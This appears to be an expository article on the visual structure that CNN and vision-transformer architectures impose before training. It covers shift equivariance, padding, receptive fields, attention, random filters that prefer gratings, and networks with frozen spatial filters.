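# Convolutional networks, transformers and the visual structure that architecture supplies before training

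## What convolutional networks and transformers fix before training

A neural network for images is a sequence of layers, each made of many simple units. A unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. During training, an algorithm runs many images through the network and adjusts the weights step by step to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. The architecture, which training does not change, consists of the number of layers, which units are connected, and which connections must share the same weight.

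Two architectures have dominated computer vision. Convolutional networks (CNNs) go back to Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980 and to the networks that Yann LeCun trained at the end of that decade. Each unit takes input from a small patch of the layer below, and the network applies the same filters at every position. The vision transformer (ViT) described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. Convolutional networks carry more assumptions about images than transformers do. Researchers call these assumptions inductive biases, or priors, and they make a learning system favour some solutions over others before training.

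Interpreting almost any finding about a trained network requires a fairly exact idea of what its architecture fixes before training. Units that respond to edges, or responses that resemble recordings from the visual cortex, may result from training, but they may also appear in an untrained network, where the architecture, the images or the method of measurement has to account for them.

### A convolutional layer and its two constraints

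A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Suppose the next layer has 64 maps, each a grid of 224 by 224 units, for a total of 3,211,264 units. If every unit took input from every number in the image, the layer would need about 4.8×10^11 weights (adjustable numbers). The Stanford course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks* point out that even a single such unit needs 120,000 weights for an image of 200 by 200 pixels, and that a network with so many weights soon overfits, fitting chance details of its training images.

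A convolutional layer cuts the count in two steps. Under local connectivity, each unit takes input only from the 3×3 square of pixels around its own position. That leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights per unit and about 87 million for the layer. Weight sharing then makes all the units of one map use the same 27 weights, which together form a filter. Now the layer has 64 filters of 27 weights and 64 biases: 1,792 numbers. In symbols, the unit at row i and column j of map m computes

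y(i, j, m) = ReLU( β(m) + Σ w(a, b, c, m) · x(i + a, j + b, c) ),

where the sum runs over the three colours c and over a and b from −1 to 1. Local connectivity is the short range of a and b. Weight sharing shows in what w lacks, since it has no index for i or j.

Local connection and weight sharing are independent constraints. Local connection divides the number of weights by about 5,600, and sharing divides it again by 50,176, the number of positions in the map. Both constraints hold before training, so even a layer with random weights applies each filter in the same way across the whole image, and each of its maps is a distorted picture of the input that keeps its spatial layout.

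Most convolutional networks also contain pooling, which combines neighbouring responses into one by taking their maximum, sum or average. The pooling window usually moves two positions at a time, which shrinks a 224×224 map to 112×112. The step size is called the stride, and keeping only every second position is called subsampling.

### What happens when the image moves

Weight sharing has a consequence that textbooks often describe as the main virtue of convolution. If the image moves five pixels to the right, the response map moves five pixels to the right too, because the same filter is waiting at the new position. This property is translation equivariance. Invariance is stronger: the response does not change at all. With F for the network and Shift for any displacement, Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, writes the two conditions as

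Shift(F(X)) = F(Shift(X)) for equivariance, and F(X) = F(Shift(X)) for invariance.

If a feature map only shifts when an object moves, the sum of its values stays the same, so a network that ends by summing each map over all positions (global pooling) should give the same answer wherever the object is. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, prove this for any network whose layers all have a stride of one. The argument fails for practical networks, which have larger strides.

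Zhang shows the failure with a row of eight numbers. Max-pooling takes the larger value of each pair. In the table, numbers shifted off the right end of the row reappear on the left.

| Shift of the input | Input | After pooling with stride 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 | 2 |
| One step | 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 4 |
| Two steps | 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 2 |

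When a pooling layer has a stride of two, shifting its input by two steps moves its output by one place, as equivariance requires. Shifting the input by one step can change the output values and their sum. Each further pooling layer doubles the shift that the network handles exactly, so after five layers it handles only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels exactly. InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks that Azulay and Weiss tested, subsamples by a factor of 60, so it is exactly invariant to only one in 3,600 displacements.

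The effect on real classifiers is large. Azulay and Weiss moved or rescaled 1,000 photographs by a single pixel and counted how often the top label changed. It changed nearly 30% of the time in some networks when the photographs were shrunk and placed on a black background, and about 6% of the time for ordinary crops in three networks from the PyTorch library. The networks had been trained on randomly displaced crops, but this made them invariant only for familiar pictures. Their predictions hardly changed on images that closely resembled the training set, while the failure rate returned to nearly 30% on unusual images. An architecture without subsampling guarantees invariance for any picture. Azulay and Weiss built such a network for the tiny images of CIFAR-10, and it was perfectly invariant with about the same accuracy, roughly 80%, as its subsampled counterpart. For large images, this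 approach requires too much computation.

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before subsampling. Zhang splits max-pooling into a dense maximum at every position and a subsampling step, and puts a small blur between them. The row in the table then gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 without a shift and 0.75 four times with a shift of one. The two outputs still differ, but their sums are now equal. In ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, the strongest blur raised the rate of consistent predictions by 2.1 percentage points, and accuracy rose as well. Blurring only partly solves the problem, because the next nonlinear function can bring back the fine detail that causes it. Azulay and Weiss still saw about 15% of predictions change in Zhang's blurred networks when the photographs were shrunk. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) choose the sampling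 grid separately for each image, so that the grid shifts with the picture. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) extends the blurring approach to the nonlinear layers.

Pooling is also thought to make networks tolerant of small distortions. Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* by warping images slightly and measuring how much each layer's response changed, relative to the typical distance between the responses to two unrelated images. With random weights, networks with max-pooling were less sensitive to warping than networks without pooling. Training made the networks with pooling more sensitive and those without it less sensitive, until both showed nearly the same pattern across layers. Pooling therefore imposes a prior that is clear in an untrained network, but one cannot assume that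 this prior still explains the trained network's behaviour.

### Borders

Displacement runs into a second difficulty at the edge of the image. A 3×3 filter centred on a corner pixel reaches outside the picture, and most networks fill the missing places with zeros. A blank image is enough to show what follows. Take a row of seven ones, add a zero at each end, and let every unit sum its own input and its two neighbours. Repeat this for three layers:

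| Layer | Response along the row |
|---|---|
| Input | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| 1 | 2 3 3 3 3 3 2 |
| 2 | 5 8 9 9 9 8 5 |
| 3 | 13 22 26 27 26 22 13 |

By the third layer, each unit's value indicates how far the unit is from the nearest edge, even though the input was uniform and the network was untrained.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for this signal in networks trained to classify photographs. They froze the weights and fitted a small readout, a single 3×3 convolution without padding, to output an image that brightens steadily from one side to the other. This target was the same for every photograph, so the photographs' content could not help predict it. The output's correlation with the target was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, and higher still on plain white images. The same readout applied directly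 to photographs gave a correlation of 0.01.

Removing the zero-padding from VGG16 lowered its score from 0.74 to 0.38, though the comparison is rough because the weights had been trained with the padding in place. The readout alone, with a border of zeros two wide and no trained network beneath it, reached 0.40, which is a cleaner hint that the zeros supply information about position. In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) compared more border treatments and concluded that zero-padding drives the encoding of position and that networks without padding do not encode it. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) gives the simplest demonstration, in which one convolutional layer followed by a global maximum can classify perfectly where in an image a patch lies, because a filter's strongest response can fall outside the picture for one location and inside it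 for another.

The border makes position available, but the training task affects how much of it the network carries forward. Islam, Jia and Bruce trained a VGG network to label every pixel of a scene, a task in which location matters, and recovered position from it with a score of 0.98.

### Receptive fields

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the image that can affect it. Its size depends only on the filter sizes and strides. Each layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by the distance in image pixels between neighbouring units in the layer below. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the general formula. For three blocks, each a 3×3 convolution followed by 2×2 pooling with stride 2, the sum is as follows.

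| Layer | Distance between input units, in pixels | Pixels added | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Pooling 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Convolution 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Pooling 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Convolution 3 | 4 | 8 | 18 |
| Pooling 3 | 4 | 4 | 22 |

The calculation of receptive field size doesn't use the weights, so deeper units respond to larger regions in every network of this design, trained or not. Receptive fields also widen along the brain's visual pathway, but this resemblance is evidence only about the design. Without pooling, three stacked 3×3 convolutions would have a receptive field only 7 pixels wide.

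The formula gives the pixels that can affect a unit but not how strongly each one does. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, computed how much a unit's output changes when a pixel changes slightly, and called the region with a non-negligible effect the effective receptive field. It is much smaller than the full receptive field because pixels near the centre have more paths to the unit. In one dimension, three layers of filters three wide give a receptive field of seven pixels. The central pixel can reach the top unit along seven paths, its neighbours along six each, the next pair along three each, and the outermost pixels along one each. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, which gives 49 paths from the centre and one from each corner.

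As layers are added, this profile approaches a Gaussian. Its width grows with the square root of the number of layers, whereas the theoretical field grows linearly. Going from 3 layers to 48 widens the theoretical field from 7 pixels to 97 but makes the Gaussian only four times as wide. Luo and colleagues prove that the same holds for random weights. Each pixel's average effect is then zero, because positive and negative weights cancel, but the spread of its possible effects follows a Gaussian across the field. An untrained network should therefore respond strongly to the centre of the field and weakly to its rim.

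Training changes the width of the effective receptive field. In a residual network for labelling street scenes, Luo and colleagues calculated a theoretical field of 505 by 505 pixels. The effective field measured about 100 pixels across with random weights and nearly 150 after training. Its Gaussian fall-off was already present before training. Drawing larger initial weights for the rim of each filter than for its centre also widens the effective field before any training.

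### Patches and attention

A vision transformer treats an image much as a language model treats a sentence. The standard version, from Dosovitskiy and colleagues, divides a 224×224 image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels, or 768 numbers. The same matrix turns every patch into a vector. The network then adds to each vector a position embedding, a list of adjustable numbers specific to that patch's place in the grid, and puts one more vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence. It classifies the image from this token's final state.

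The vectors then pass through a stack of identical blocks. Each block starts with self-attention, which works in three steps.

1. Three matrices, the same for all patches, convert each vector into a query, a key and a value.
2. For patch i, the network multiplies its query with the key of every patch j, divides by a constant, and turns the results into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function). A large weight means that the query of i matches the key of j.
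3. The new vector for patch i is the weighted average of all the values.

Several such operations, called heads, run in parallel with different matrices. A small two-layer network then processes each patch separately, again using the same weights for every patch.

None of these steps uses a patch's position. If patches 5 and 90 change places, their queries, keys and values move with them, every pair of patches gets the same weight as before, and the two outputs swap. The class token averages over all patches, so it doesn't change. Candogan, Afzal and colleagues (2026) note in *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* that attention treats image patches as an unordered set. Without position embeddings, a transformer would give a photograph of a face the same label after its 196 patches were shuffled.

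A vision transformer distinguishes the positions of patches only through its position embeddings. These start out random, so they give each position a different vector without indicating which positions are adjacent. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, the embeddings of nearby patches resembled one another and showed a pattern of rows and columns. Since nothing in the random vectors or the model's connections favours a grid, this is one of the clearer cases of spatial structure that comes from learning. Position embeddings improved accuracy less than one might expect. In a test that fitted a linear readout to five images per class, a model scored 61.4% without them and 64.2% with them. Apparently, the model can classify many images from the contents of the patches without knowing their arrangement.

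A transformer keeps some constraints. Cutting the image into squares groups neighbouring pixels together. Applying one matrix to all patches is weight sharing, and the patch step is a convolution with 16×16 filters and a stride of 16. In the base-size model that matrix has 589,824 weights. A separate matrix for every patch would require about 116 million, more than the 86 million parameters of the entire model. The attention matrices and the small two-layer networks are also shared across positions. The transformer drops locality beyond the patch. Every unit's receptive field is the whole image from the first block on, so the arithmetic of the previous section does not apply.

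A transformer's architecture does not force attention to be local, so locality has to be measured. Dosovitskiy and colleagues averaged the distance between patches, weighted by attention, and found that some heads in the lowest layers attended across most of the image while others attended mostly to nearby patches. The short distances may come from training, but neighbouring patches in photographs also tend to look alike, and attention works by matching vectors, so it could favour them for that reason alone.

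In a vision transformer, moving the image by one pixel changes the contents of every patch, for the same reason that pooling with a stride of two is not equivariant to one-pixel shifts. Moving it by exactly 16 pixels only reorders the patches, apart from those at the border, but each patch then gets a different position embedding. *Group Equivariant Stand-Alone Self-Attention For Vision* (2020) notes that when each position has its own embedding, the model has to learn to recognise a pattern separately at every position. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) restores equivariance by replacing the strided patch step, the position encoding and two forms of attention that many later transformers use to reduce computation.

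Locality can also be added back to a transformer. Candogan and colleagues multiply the attention scores by factors that decay with the distance between patches along several winding paths through the grid. This added less than 0.0015% more parameters and raised accuracy by up to 8.7% on individual tasks with 1,000 training images each, but by no more than 0.9% when they trained small models on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet. We would expect this difference if transformers can also learn locality from enough data.

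### Four things that "untrained" can mean

Experiments that try to isolate the contribution of architecture usually involve an untrained network, and papers use "untrained" for at least four different set-ups.

In the simplest case, the weights are random and never updated, as in Ruderman and colleagues' measurements at initialisation. Any structure in the responses then comes from the architecture, the input images, the measurement or the distribution from which the weights were drawn. That distribution is easy to overlook, but when Ruderman and colleagues smoothed the random filters before using them, the untrained network became more tolerant of warped images.

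Experimenters often keep a network's weights random but fit a readout on top, a simple and usually linear model that maps the network's responses to labels or brain recordings. The readout is learned from data, and one that maps a thousand units to ten classes has ten thousand adjustable weights. A good score shows that the random network's responses contain the information in an accessible form. Showing that the network made it accessible requires a comparison with the same readout fitted to the raw pixels. Islam, Jia and Bruce had this comparison, and their readout scored 0.01 without a network.

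A third set-up trains all the weights of a randomly initialised network on one image, using an optimiser that adjusts them thousands of times. "Untrained" here means only that the network learned from no other images, so anything it adds to the information in that image must come from its architecture and the fitting process.

Finally, researchers take a trained network and shuffle the weights within each layer. This destroys the arrangement that made a filter an edge detector but keeps the same set of values, including a few very large weights if training produced them. A shuffled network is a stricter comparison than a randomly initialized one. If the shuffled network shares a property with the intact network that a randomly initialized one lacks, the property depends on the sizes of the trained weights, not their pattern. The word "untrained" is best kept for random weights that have never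 been updated, with a mention of anything fitted on top.

### Comparing a network with the brain

Two systems with different numbers of units, such as a network and a piece of cortex, have no common scale for comparing single responses. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead compares how each system's responses differ between stimuli. If both systems are shown a cat, a dog and a car, RSA measures how far apart each system's responses are for each pair of images, then checks whether the two systems rank the pairs in the same order. The distances below are invented.

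| Pair | Cortex | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 3 | 5 |
| Cat and car | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| Dog and car | 0.8 | 7 | 9 |

Network A puts the pairs in the same order as the cortex, so the rank correlation is 1, whatever the units of measurement. For Network B it is −0.5. Three pairs have only six possible orders, so a perfect match would happen by luck one time in six. Real studies therefore use many more images (100 images make 4,950 pairs). RSA fits no readout, which is an advantage for studying what random weights can do, but it does not show why two systems agree. If the cat and the dog both sat on grass and the car on a grey road, Network A's perfect score might come from the background colour.

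Many of these comparisons concern the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first cortical area to process visual input. In 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described two types of cell in the V1 of cats. Simple cells respond best to a bar or edge at a particular angle and place. Complex cells also have a preferred angle, but still respond if the bar or edge shifts slightly. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell pools the outputs of several simple cells. V1 is also retinotopic, meaning that neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring places in the visual field. The xcorr neuroscience blog post *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* cites Hubel and Wiesel's estimate that the centres of neighbouring cells' receptive fields lie less than half a field apart.

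A convolutional layer is retinotopic by construction, because the unit at row i and column j takes its input from around that place in the image. A map of the visual field is therefore expected even in an untrained convolutional network. Weight sharing only approximates the cortex. As xcorr points out, the eye resolves far more detail at the centre of gaze than at the edge, and V1 overrepresents some orientations in some parts of the visual field, whereas a convolutional layer repeats the same filters everywhere. Random filters prefer oriented patterns when followed by pooling, even though the preference for oriented edges is the property people have most readily attributed to visual experience. A convolutional layer with pooling has the same structure that Hubel and Wiesel proposed, filters followed by pooling over nearby places.

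## Random filters with pooling: why untrained units prefer oriented gratings

In 2009, Kevin Jarrett and colleagues passed photographs through one convolutional layer with random filters, pooled the responses and fitted a linear readout on top. On Caltech-101, a set of images in 101 object categories, this network classified 53% correctly. Training the filters, first without labels and then with them, raised the score only to 54.2%. Nicolas Pinto and colleagues, who compared thousands of pooling architectures the same year, also found that random weights performed only slightly worse than trained ones.

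These results were surprising because a random filter looks like static. A recent textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), still describes the output of an untrained convolutional layer as "nonsense" and presents oriented edge and blob detectors as the usual outcome of training. In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011), Saxe, Koh and colleagues studied the unit that pools a filter's responses instead of the filter itself. They found that the image that activates this unit most strongly is a grating, a pattern of parallel stripes whose brightness varies as a sine wave. Physiologists use the same stimulus to find the preferred angle of a cell in V1.

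### The best input is a single sine wave

The unit in their analysis slides a filter f of k×k weights over a patch x of n×n pixels, squares the response at every position and adds up the squares:

p(x) = Σ (f ∗ x)²,

where f ∗ x is the map of filter responses. Raising the contrast of a patch always raises p, so the comparison includes only patches whose squared pixel values add up to one. Saxe and colleagues also let the filter wrap around, so that a filter hanging over the right edge picks up pixels from the left edge. This variant, circular convolution, is what makes an exact answer possible.

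They prove that the best input is

x(m, s) = (√2 / n) · cos( 2π(v·m + h·s) / n + φ ),

where m is the row and s the column. This grating has v cycles from top to bottom and h cycles from left to right. The pair (v, h) is the frequency at which the filter has its largest amplitude. The phase φ, which sets where the stripes fall, can take any value. If the filter's amplitude is largest at frequency zero, the best input is a uniform patch instead, and some random filters do fall into this exception.

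The proof uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of sine waves. Let F(v, h) be the filter's amplitude at each frequency and X(v, h) the patch's amplitude, scaled so that the squares |X|² add up to one. Convolution can change the size and position of a sine wave but never its frequency, so it simply multiplies X by F at each frequency. The Fourier transform also preserves sums of squares, which gives

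p(x) = Σ |F(v, h)|² · |X(v, h)|².

The weights |X|² are never negative and add up to one, so p(x) is a weighted average of the filter's squared amplitudes. This average is largest when all the weight is on the largest squared amplitude, so the best patch puts all its energy at the filter's strongest frequency. A patch with real pixel values has to split that energy equally between (v, h) and (−v, −h), and the two components add up to one cosine. The cosine's phase doesn't affect p(x), because the formula contains only the magnitudes of the amplitudes.

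The proof works for any filter. Random weights never spread their energy perfectly evenly over the frequencies, so one frequency has the most energy by chance, and the pooled unit responds most strongly to a pure grating at that frequency.

### An example with four weights

One example uses the filter (1, −2, 0, 1) on a row of eight pixels that wraps around. A wave on this row can have from zero to four cycles. For a wave with q cycles, the filter's amplitude is the size of 1 − 2e^(−2πiq/8) + e^(−6πiq/8), and the square of that amplitude is the unit's response to a wave of energy one.

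| Cycles in eight pixels | Response | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.76 | 17% |
| 2 | 10 | 98% |
| 3 | 10.24 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 39% |

We can check the value for two cycles by hand. The wave 0.5, 0, −0.5, 0, repeated once, gives filter responses of 0.5, −1.5, −0.5 and 1.5, also repeated, and their squares add up to 10. Moving the wave by half a pixel gives pixel values of 0.35, −0.35, −0.35 and 0.35 and filter responses of −0.71, −1.41, 0.71 and 1.41, again repeated. Every response changes, but the sum of squares is still 10.

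The unit responds most strongly to a pure wave with three cycles, but its tuning is broad. Its response to three cycles is about 2% higher than its response to two, and changing the last weight from 1 to 1.1 makes two cycles the preferred stimulus. An equal mixture of the two waves, which is not a sine wave, reaches 99% of the maximum response. Random noise of the same energy gives an average response of 6, or 59% of the maximum. Anyone who recorded only the best stimulus would classify this unit as a grating detector and miss how weakly it discriminates.

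### Orientation

In two dimensions, a frequency consists of two numbers, which together set the spacing and angle of the stripes. The strongest frequency therefore always has an orientation, unless it is zero. A 2×2 filter with rows (1, −2) and (2, 1), applied to a 4×4 patch that wraps around, shows how large the effect of angle can be.

| Stripes | Cycles down and across (v, h) | Response |
|---|---|---|
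| Vertical | (0, 1) | 10 |
| Horizontal | (1, 0) | 10 |
| From top left to bottom right | (1, −1) | 20 |
| From top right to bottom left | (1, 1) | 0 |

The two diagonal gratings have the same spacing and energy, but one produces the largest response of any pattern with that energy and the other produces none. The unit is orientation selective, and its response does not depend on where the stripes fall, which is how Hubel and Wiesel described complex cells. The preferred angle differs from one random filter to another, so a layer with many of them covers many orientations before any training.

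Convolution matters to the preference for oriented gratings. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) reports that untrained vision transformers do not arrange images by the angle of a line.

### From circular to ordinary convolution

Convolutions in real networks do not wrap around the edges of the input. For filters that stay inside the patch, Saxe and colleagues prove that some sine wave produces a response within K/n of the maximum, where K = 4k³‖f‖² and ‖f‖² is the sum of the squared weights.

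Ordinary and circular convolution give identical responses in the interior, and the circular version adds fewer than 2kn responses at the border. Each added response involves k² pixels of the sine wave, none larger than √2/n, so its square is at most ‖f‖² · 2k²/n². The squares therefore sum to at most 4k³‖f‖²/n, which shrinks towards zero as the patch grows.

The bound is informative only if the patch is more than four times as wide as the filter, because the response to a wave of energy one can never exceed k²‖f‖² and the permitted shortfall, (4k³/n)‖f‖², must be smaller than that. Saxe and colleagues illustrate their result with 6×6 filters on 20×20 patches, where the permitted shortfall is 43‖f‖² and the largest conceivable response is 36‖f‖². In their classification experiments, the filters were at least 4 pixels wide and the pooling windows at most 9, so no architecture with a stride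 of one met the condition. The evidence at these sizes is numerical. The best inputs that Saxe and colleagues computed for ordinary convolution resemble the circular ones except near the edges, and Jarrett's group had already searched for the best inputs to its own units and often found sine waves that could shift with little effect on the response.

The theorem also covers only one layer that squares and sums, whereas most current networks use ReLUs and max pooling. Similar one-layer reasoning appears in the dispute over saliency maps, the heat maps that mark which pixels influenced a classifier's decision.

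### How much the random filters help a classifier

Saxe and colleagues then tested whether this built-in selectivity helps networks recognise objects. They chose 11 combinations of filter size, pooling size and stride, built each network with and without weight sharing, and fed the outputs to a linear classifier. The proof doesn't hold without weight sharing, because each position has its own random filter and the filtering no longer multiplies each frequency by a single number.

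Sharing the filter raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 percentage points on greyscale pictures from NORB, a set of photographs of toys in different poses and lighting, and by 1.5 points on greyscale CIFAR-10. Drawing the weights from a uniform, Laplacian or Gaussian distribution made no difference, as long as it was centred on zero.

These gains are smaller than one might expect from the theorem. Networks without weight sharing still did significantly better than the same kind of classifier on raw pixels, which scored 72.6% on NORB and 28.2% on CIFAR-10. The best random network reached 53.2% on CIFAR-10, 25 points higher than the raw-pixel classifier. Weight sharing accounts for only a small part of that difference, so most of it probably comes from local filters, squaring and pooling, which give the classifier many nonlinear combinations of neighbouring pixels.

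Training improved all 11 architectures. The best network reached 59.5% on CIFAR-10 after its filters were learned without labels and then fine-tuned with labels. Fine-tuning lasted only 80 optimiser steps, so the 6.3-point gap over random filters is a low estimate of what learning can add. Still, many trained networks scored below random networks that had better filter and pooling sizes.

Architectures that did well with random weights also tended to do well after training. On both NORB and CIFAR-10, the architecture that did best after training was among the top three with random weights. Saxe and colleagues proposed using random weights to screen architectures, which cut the time per candidate from 3.6 hours to 0.1 on NORB and from 28.1 hours to 1 on CIFAR-10. This kind of search, over the first layer of a two-layer network, raised the trained accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.6% to 73.1%. They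 did not determine whether the correlation would hold in deeper networks.

Their best-known number is 95.2% on NORB, from a single layer of 48 random filters with a fitted classifier.

| Method | Accuracy on NORB |
|---|---|
| Features from K-means clustering | 97.2% |
| Tiled convolutional network, trained | 96.1% |
| Random filters, square pooling | 95.2% |
| Convolutional network of Jarrett's group, trained | 94.4% |
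| Support vector machine | 88.4% |

The tiled network is the trained network most similar to the random one, with the same filter and pooling sizes. However, it had 16 maps instead of 48 and did not share its weights across all positions, so the 0.9-point difference does not isolate the effect of learning. The comparison does show that a high score on NORB was weak evidence for a learning algorithm. Saxe and colleagues recommended reporting a trained network's score alongside that of the same architecture with random weights.

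### What training does to first-layer filters

A random layer and a trained layer can both contain units that prefer gratings and still be quite different. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why*, measured the difference with an energy profile, which records how strongly a set of filters responds, on average, to each principal component of small image patches. These components are the patterns that account for most of the variation among patches. In photographs, they range from gradual changes in brightness to fine detail, much like frequencies.

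The average response of random filters is nearly flat across frequencies because the individual filters peak at different frequencies. Trained filters respond most to middle frequencies and little to very low or very high ones. Training changes the first layer systematically. Profiles from different random starting points correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 after training, while a trained profile had almost no correlation with its own starting point.

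Two experiments by Chowers and Weiss contradict the idea that the network needs these middle frequencies to recognise objects. When they froze the first layer at its random weights and trained the rest, deep networks performed almost exactly as well on CIFAR-10 as fully trained ones. When they trained networks on random labels, where no feature can be useful for recognising a category, they got nearly the same profile, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96.

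They explain the profile by the way gradient descent, the usual training procedure, handles photographs. In a simplified network without nonlinear steps, the energy in component i after t training steps is approximately proportional to

|1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)^t| / λᵢ,

where λᵢ is the strength of that component in the training images and η is the step size. Early in training this is proportional to λᵢ, so the filters follow the coarse patterns that dominate photographs. For components that have had enough steps, it approaches 1/λᵢ, and the filters then respond least to the patterns that are most common. At any finite time the peak lies between these extremes. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.9 or more with the profiles of real networks, including standard ones trained on ImageNet.

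Filters with this learned profile remove much of the redundancy between neighbouring places in an image. In photographs, the values of pixels ten apart have a correlation above 0.5, and trained filters reduce this to about 0.2. A random convolutional layer leaves it almost unchanged, even if its individual units prefer oriented gratings.

Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, attribute the trained filters to architecture instead. Their argument, like the proof above, starts from the fact that convolution doesn't change the frequency of a sine wave. A sine wave confined to a small window is a short striped patch called a Gabor filter, and they argue that such filters are the natural ones for any convolutional layer to learn, whatever the images. They fitted Gabor filters to every filter in trained AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG16 networks and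 found small errors at all layers.

Hadji and Wildes's argument explains why stripes are a convenient way to describe convolution, but not why training should produce them. The architecture is the same before training, when the filters are still random noise. Hadji and Wildes also did not fit their model to random filters. A 3×3 filter has only nine values, so a flexible model may fit many random filters fairly well. Chowers and Weiss strengthened one component in every image patch, and the learned profile changed as their formula predicted. That is hard to explain if the architecture alone determines the filters.

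Even after training, individual first-layer units are poor edge detectors. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Le and Kayal, 2020) tested how well single units in a trained VGG-16 could distinguish small patches containing an edge between two random colours from patches of random noise. The best first-layer unit was about 56% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. The best units reached 60% to 63% in the second layer and 87% to 98% in the third, depending on the angle. These are upper limits, because Le and Kayal chose each unit's threshold on the test patches.

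A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of colour values, so if a light-to-dark edge raises its response, the reverse edge lowers it. Detecting both requires several filters and a nonlinear step. Le and Kayal showed that a network with three filters in a hidden layer learns the task almost perfectly, while a single unit stays at chance. Squaring, as in the pooled unit of Saxe and colleagues, also removes the dependence on the edge's direction, without training.

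### Networks that keep their random filters

If freezing the first layer barely reduces a deep network's performance, the spatial filters in later layers may not need training either. Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, tested this by splitting each convolution into two steps. The spatial step filters each map separately, and the mixing step forms weighted sums of the maps at each position separately. They left all the spatial filters at their random starting values and trained only the mixing weights.

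On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, these networks performed nearly as well as versions with every weight trained, and on the two CIFAR sets the gap closed as the networks became wider. Networks with trained spatial filters and random mixing weights did far worse. The pattern held in ResNets and in ConvMixer, a more recent design with larger filters. The half-random networks were also less likely to misclassify images after small, deliberately chosen changes.

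Cazenavette and colleagues' explanation is that each random filter passes some frequencies better than others, and a large enough set of different filters covers them all, so the trained mixing weights can pick out the useful combinations. Their controls on CIFAR-100 support this explanation. Accuracy dropped sharply when every map received the same nine random filters, dropped further with filters that only average their inputs, and collapsed with filters that pass each pixel through unchanged.

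The ResNet result is less surprising given that each map had nine random 3×3 filters. Nine numbers define a 3×3 filter, and nine random filters are almost always linearly independent, so if no nonlinear step comes between filtering and mixing, the mixing weights can combine them into any 3×3 filter. The network then learns its spatial filters indirectly. By the same reasoning, one shared set of nine should be enough, so the drop in that control suggests that training does not find every filter the network could build. ConvMixer is a harder test because each map has a single random 8×8 filter.

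Other researchers freeze filters taken from trained networks instead of random ones. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, found that from the second layer on, the spatial filters of trained VGG networks are mostly built from the same few patterns. This held across filter sizes and datasets, and even when the networks were trained on random labels. A network recovered most of its performance when they froze these patterns and trained only the mixing weights.

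Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, give figures for a modern network, ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, on ImageNet.

| Spatial filters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All trained | 82.79% |
| Eight filters taken from trained networks, frozen | 82.70% |
| Eight idealised filters (blurs, differences and a sharpening filter), frozen | 82.54% |

Freezing the filters lowers accuracy by a quarter of a point at most. These networks still contained learned spatial structure, because a fully trained network determined which of the eight filters went where, and the other weights started from a pretrained model. The rest of the network also has to adapt to the filters. When Lindeberg and colleagues put the idealised filters into a finished network without further training, accuracy fell to 65.7%. Of the network's 6,624 spatial filters, 4,176 were plain blurs with no preferred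 orientation, so oriented filters were a minority.

Fixed filters can also be enough to model responses in the visual cortex. In *Spatial filters in neural network models of visual cortex*, Passi, Kazemian and Bonner (2024) used predefined wavelets, which are localised waves much like Gabor filters, and trained their network only to combine them. It rivalled a conventionally trained network in explaining how the human visual cortex responds to natural scenes, with far fewer learned weights.

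Freezing every filter can still hurt performance. In *Parameter-Efficient 3D Segmentation of Liver and Liver tumors* (2026), networks that outline structures in medical images did better with some trainable spatial filters than with none, but versions with 29% to 84% of their filters frozen did not differ significantly.

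## The deep image prior: restoring a picture with a network trained on no others

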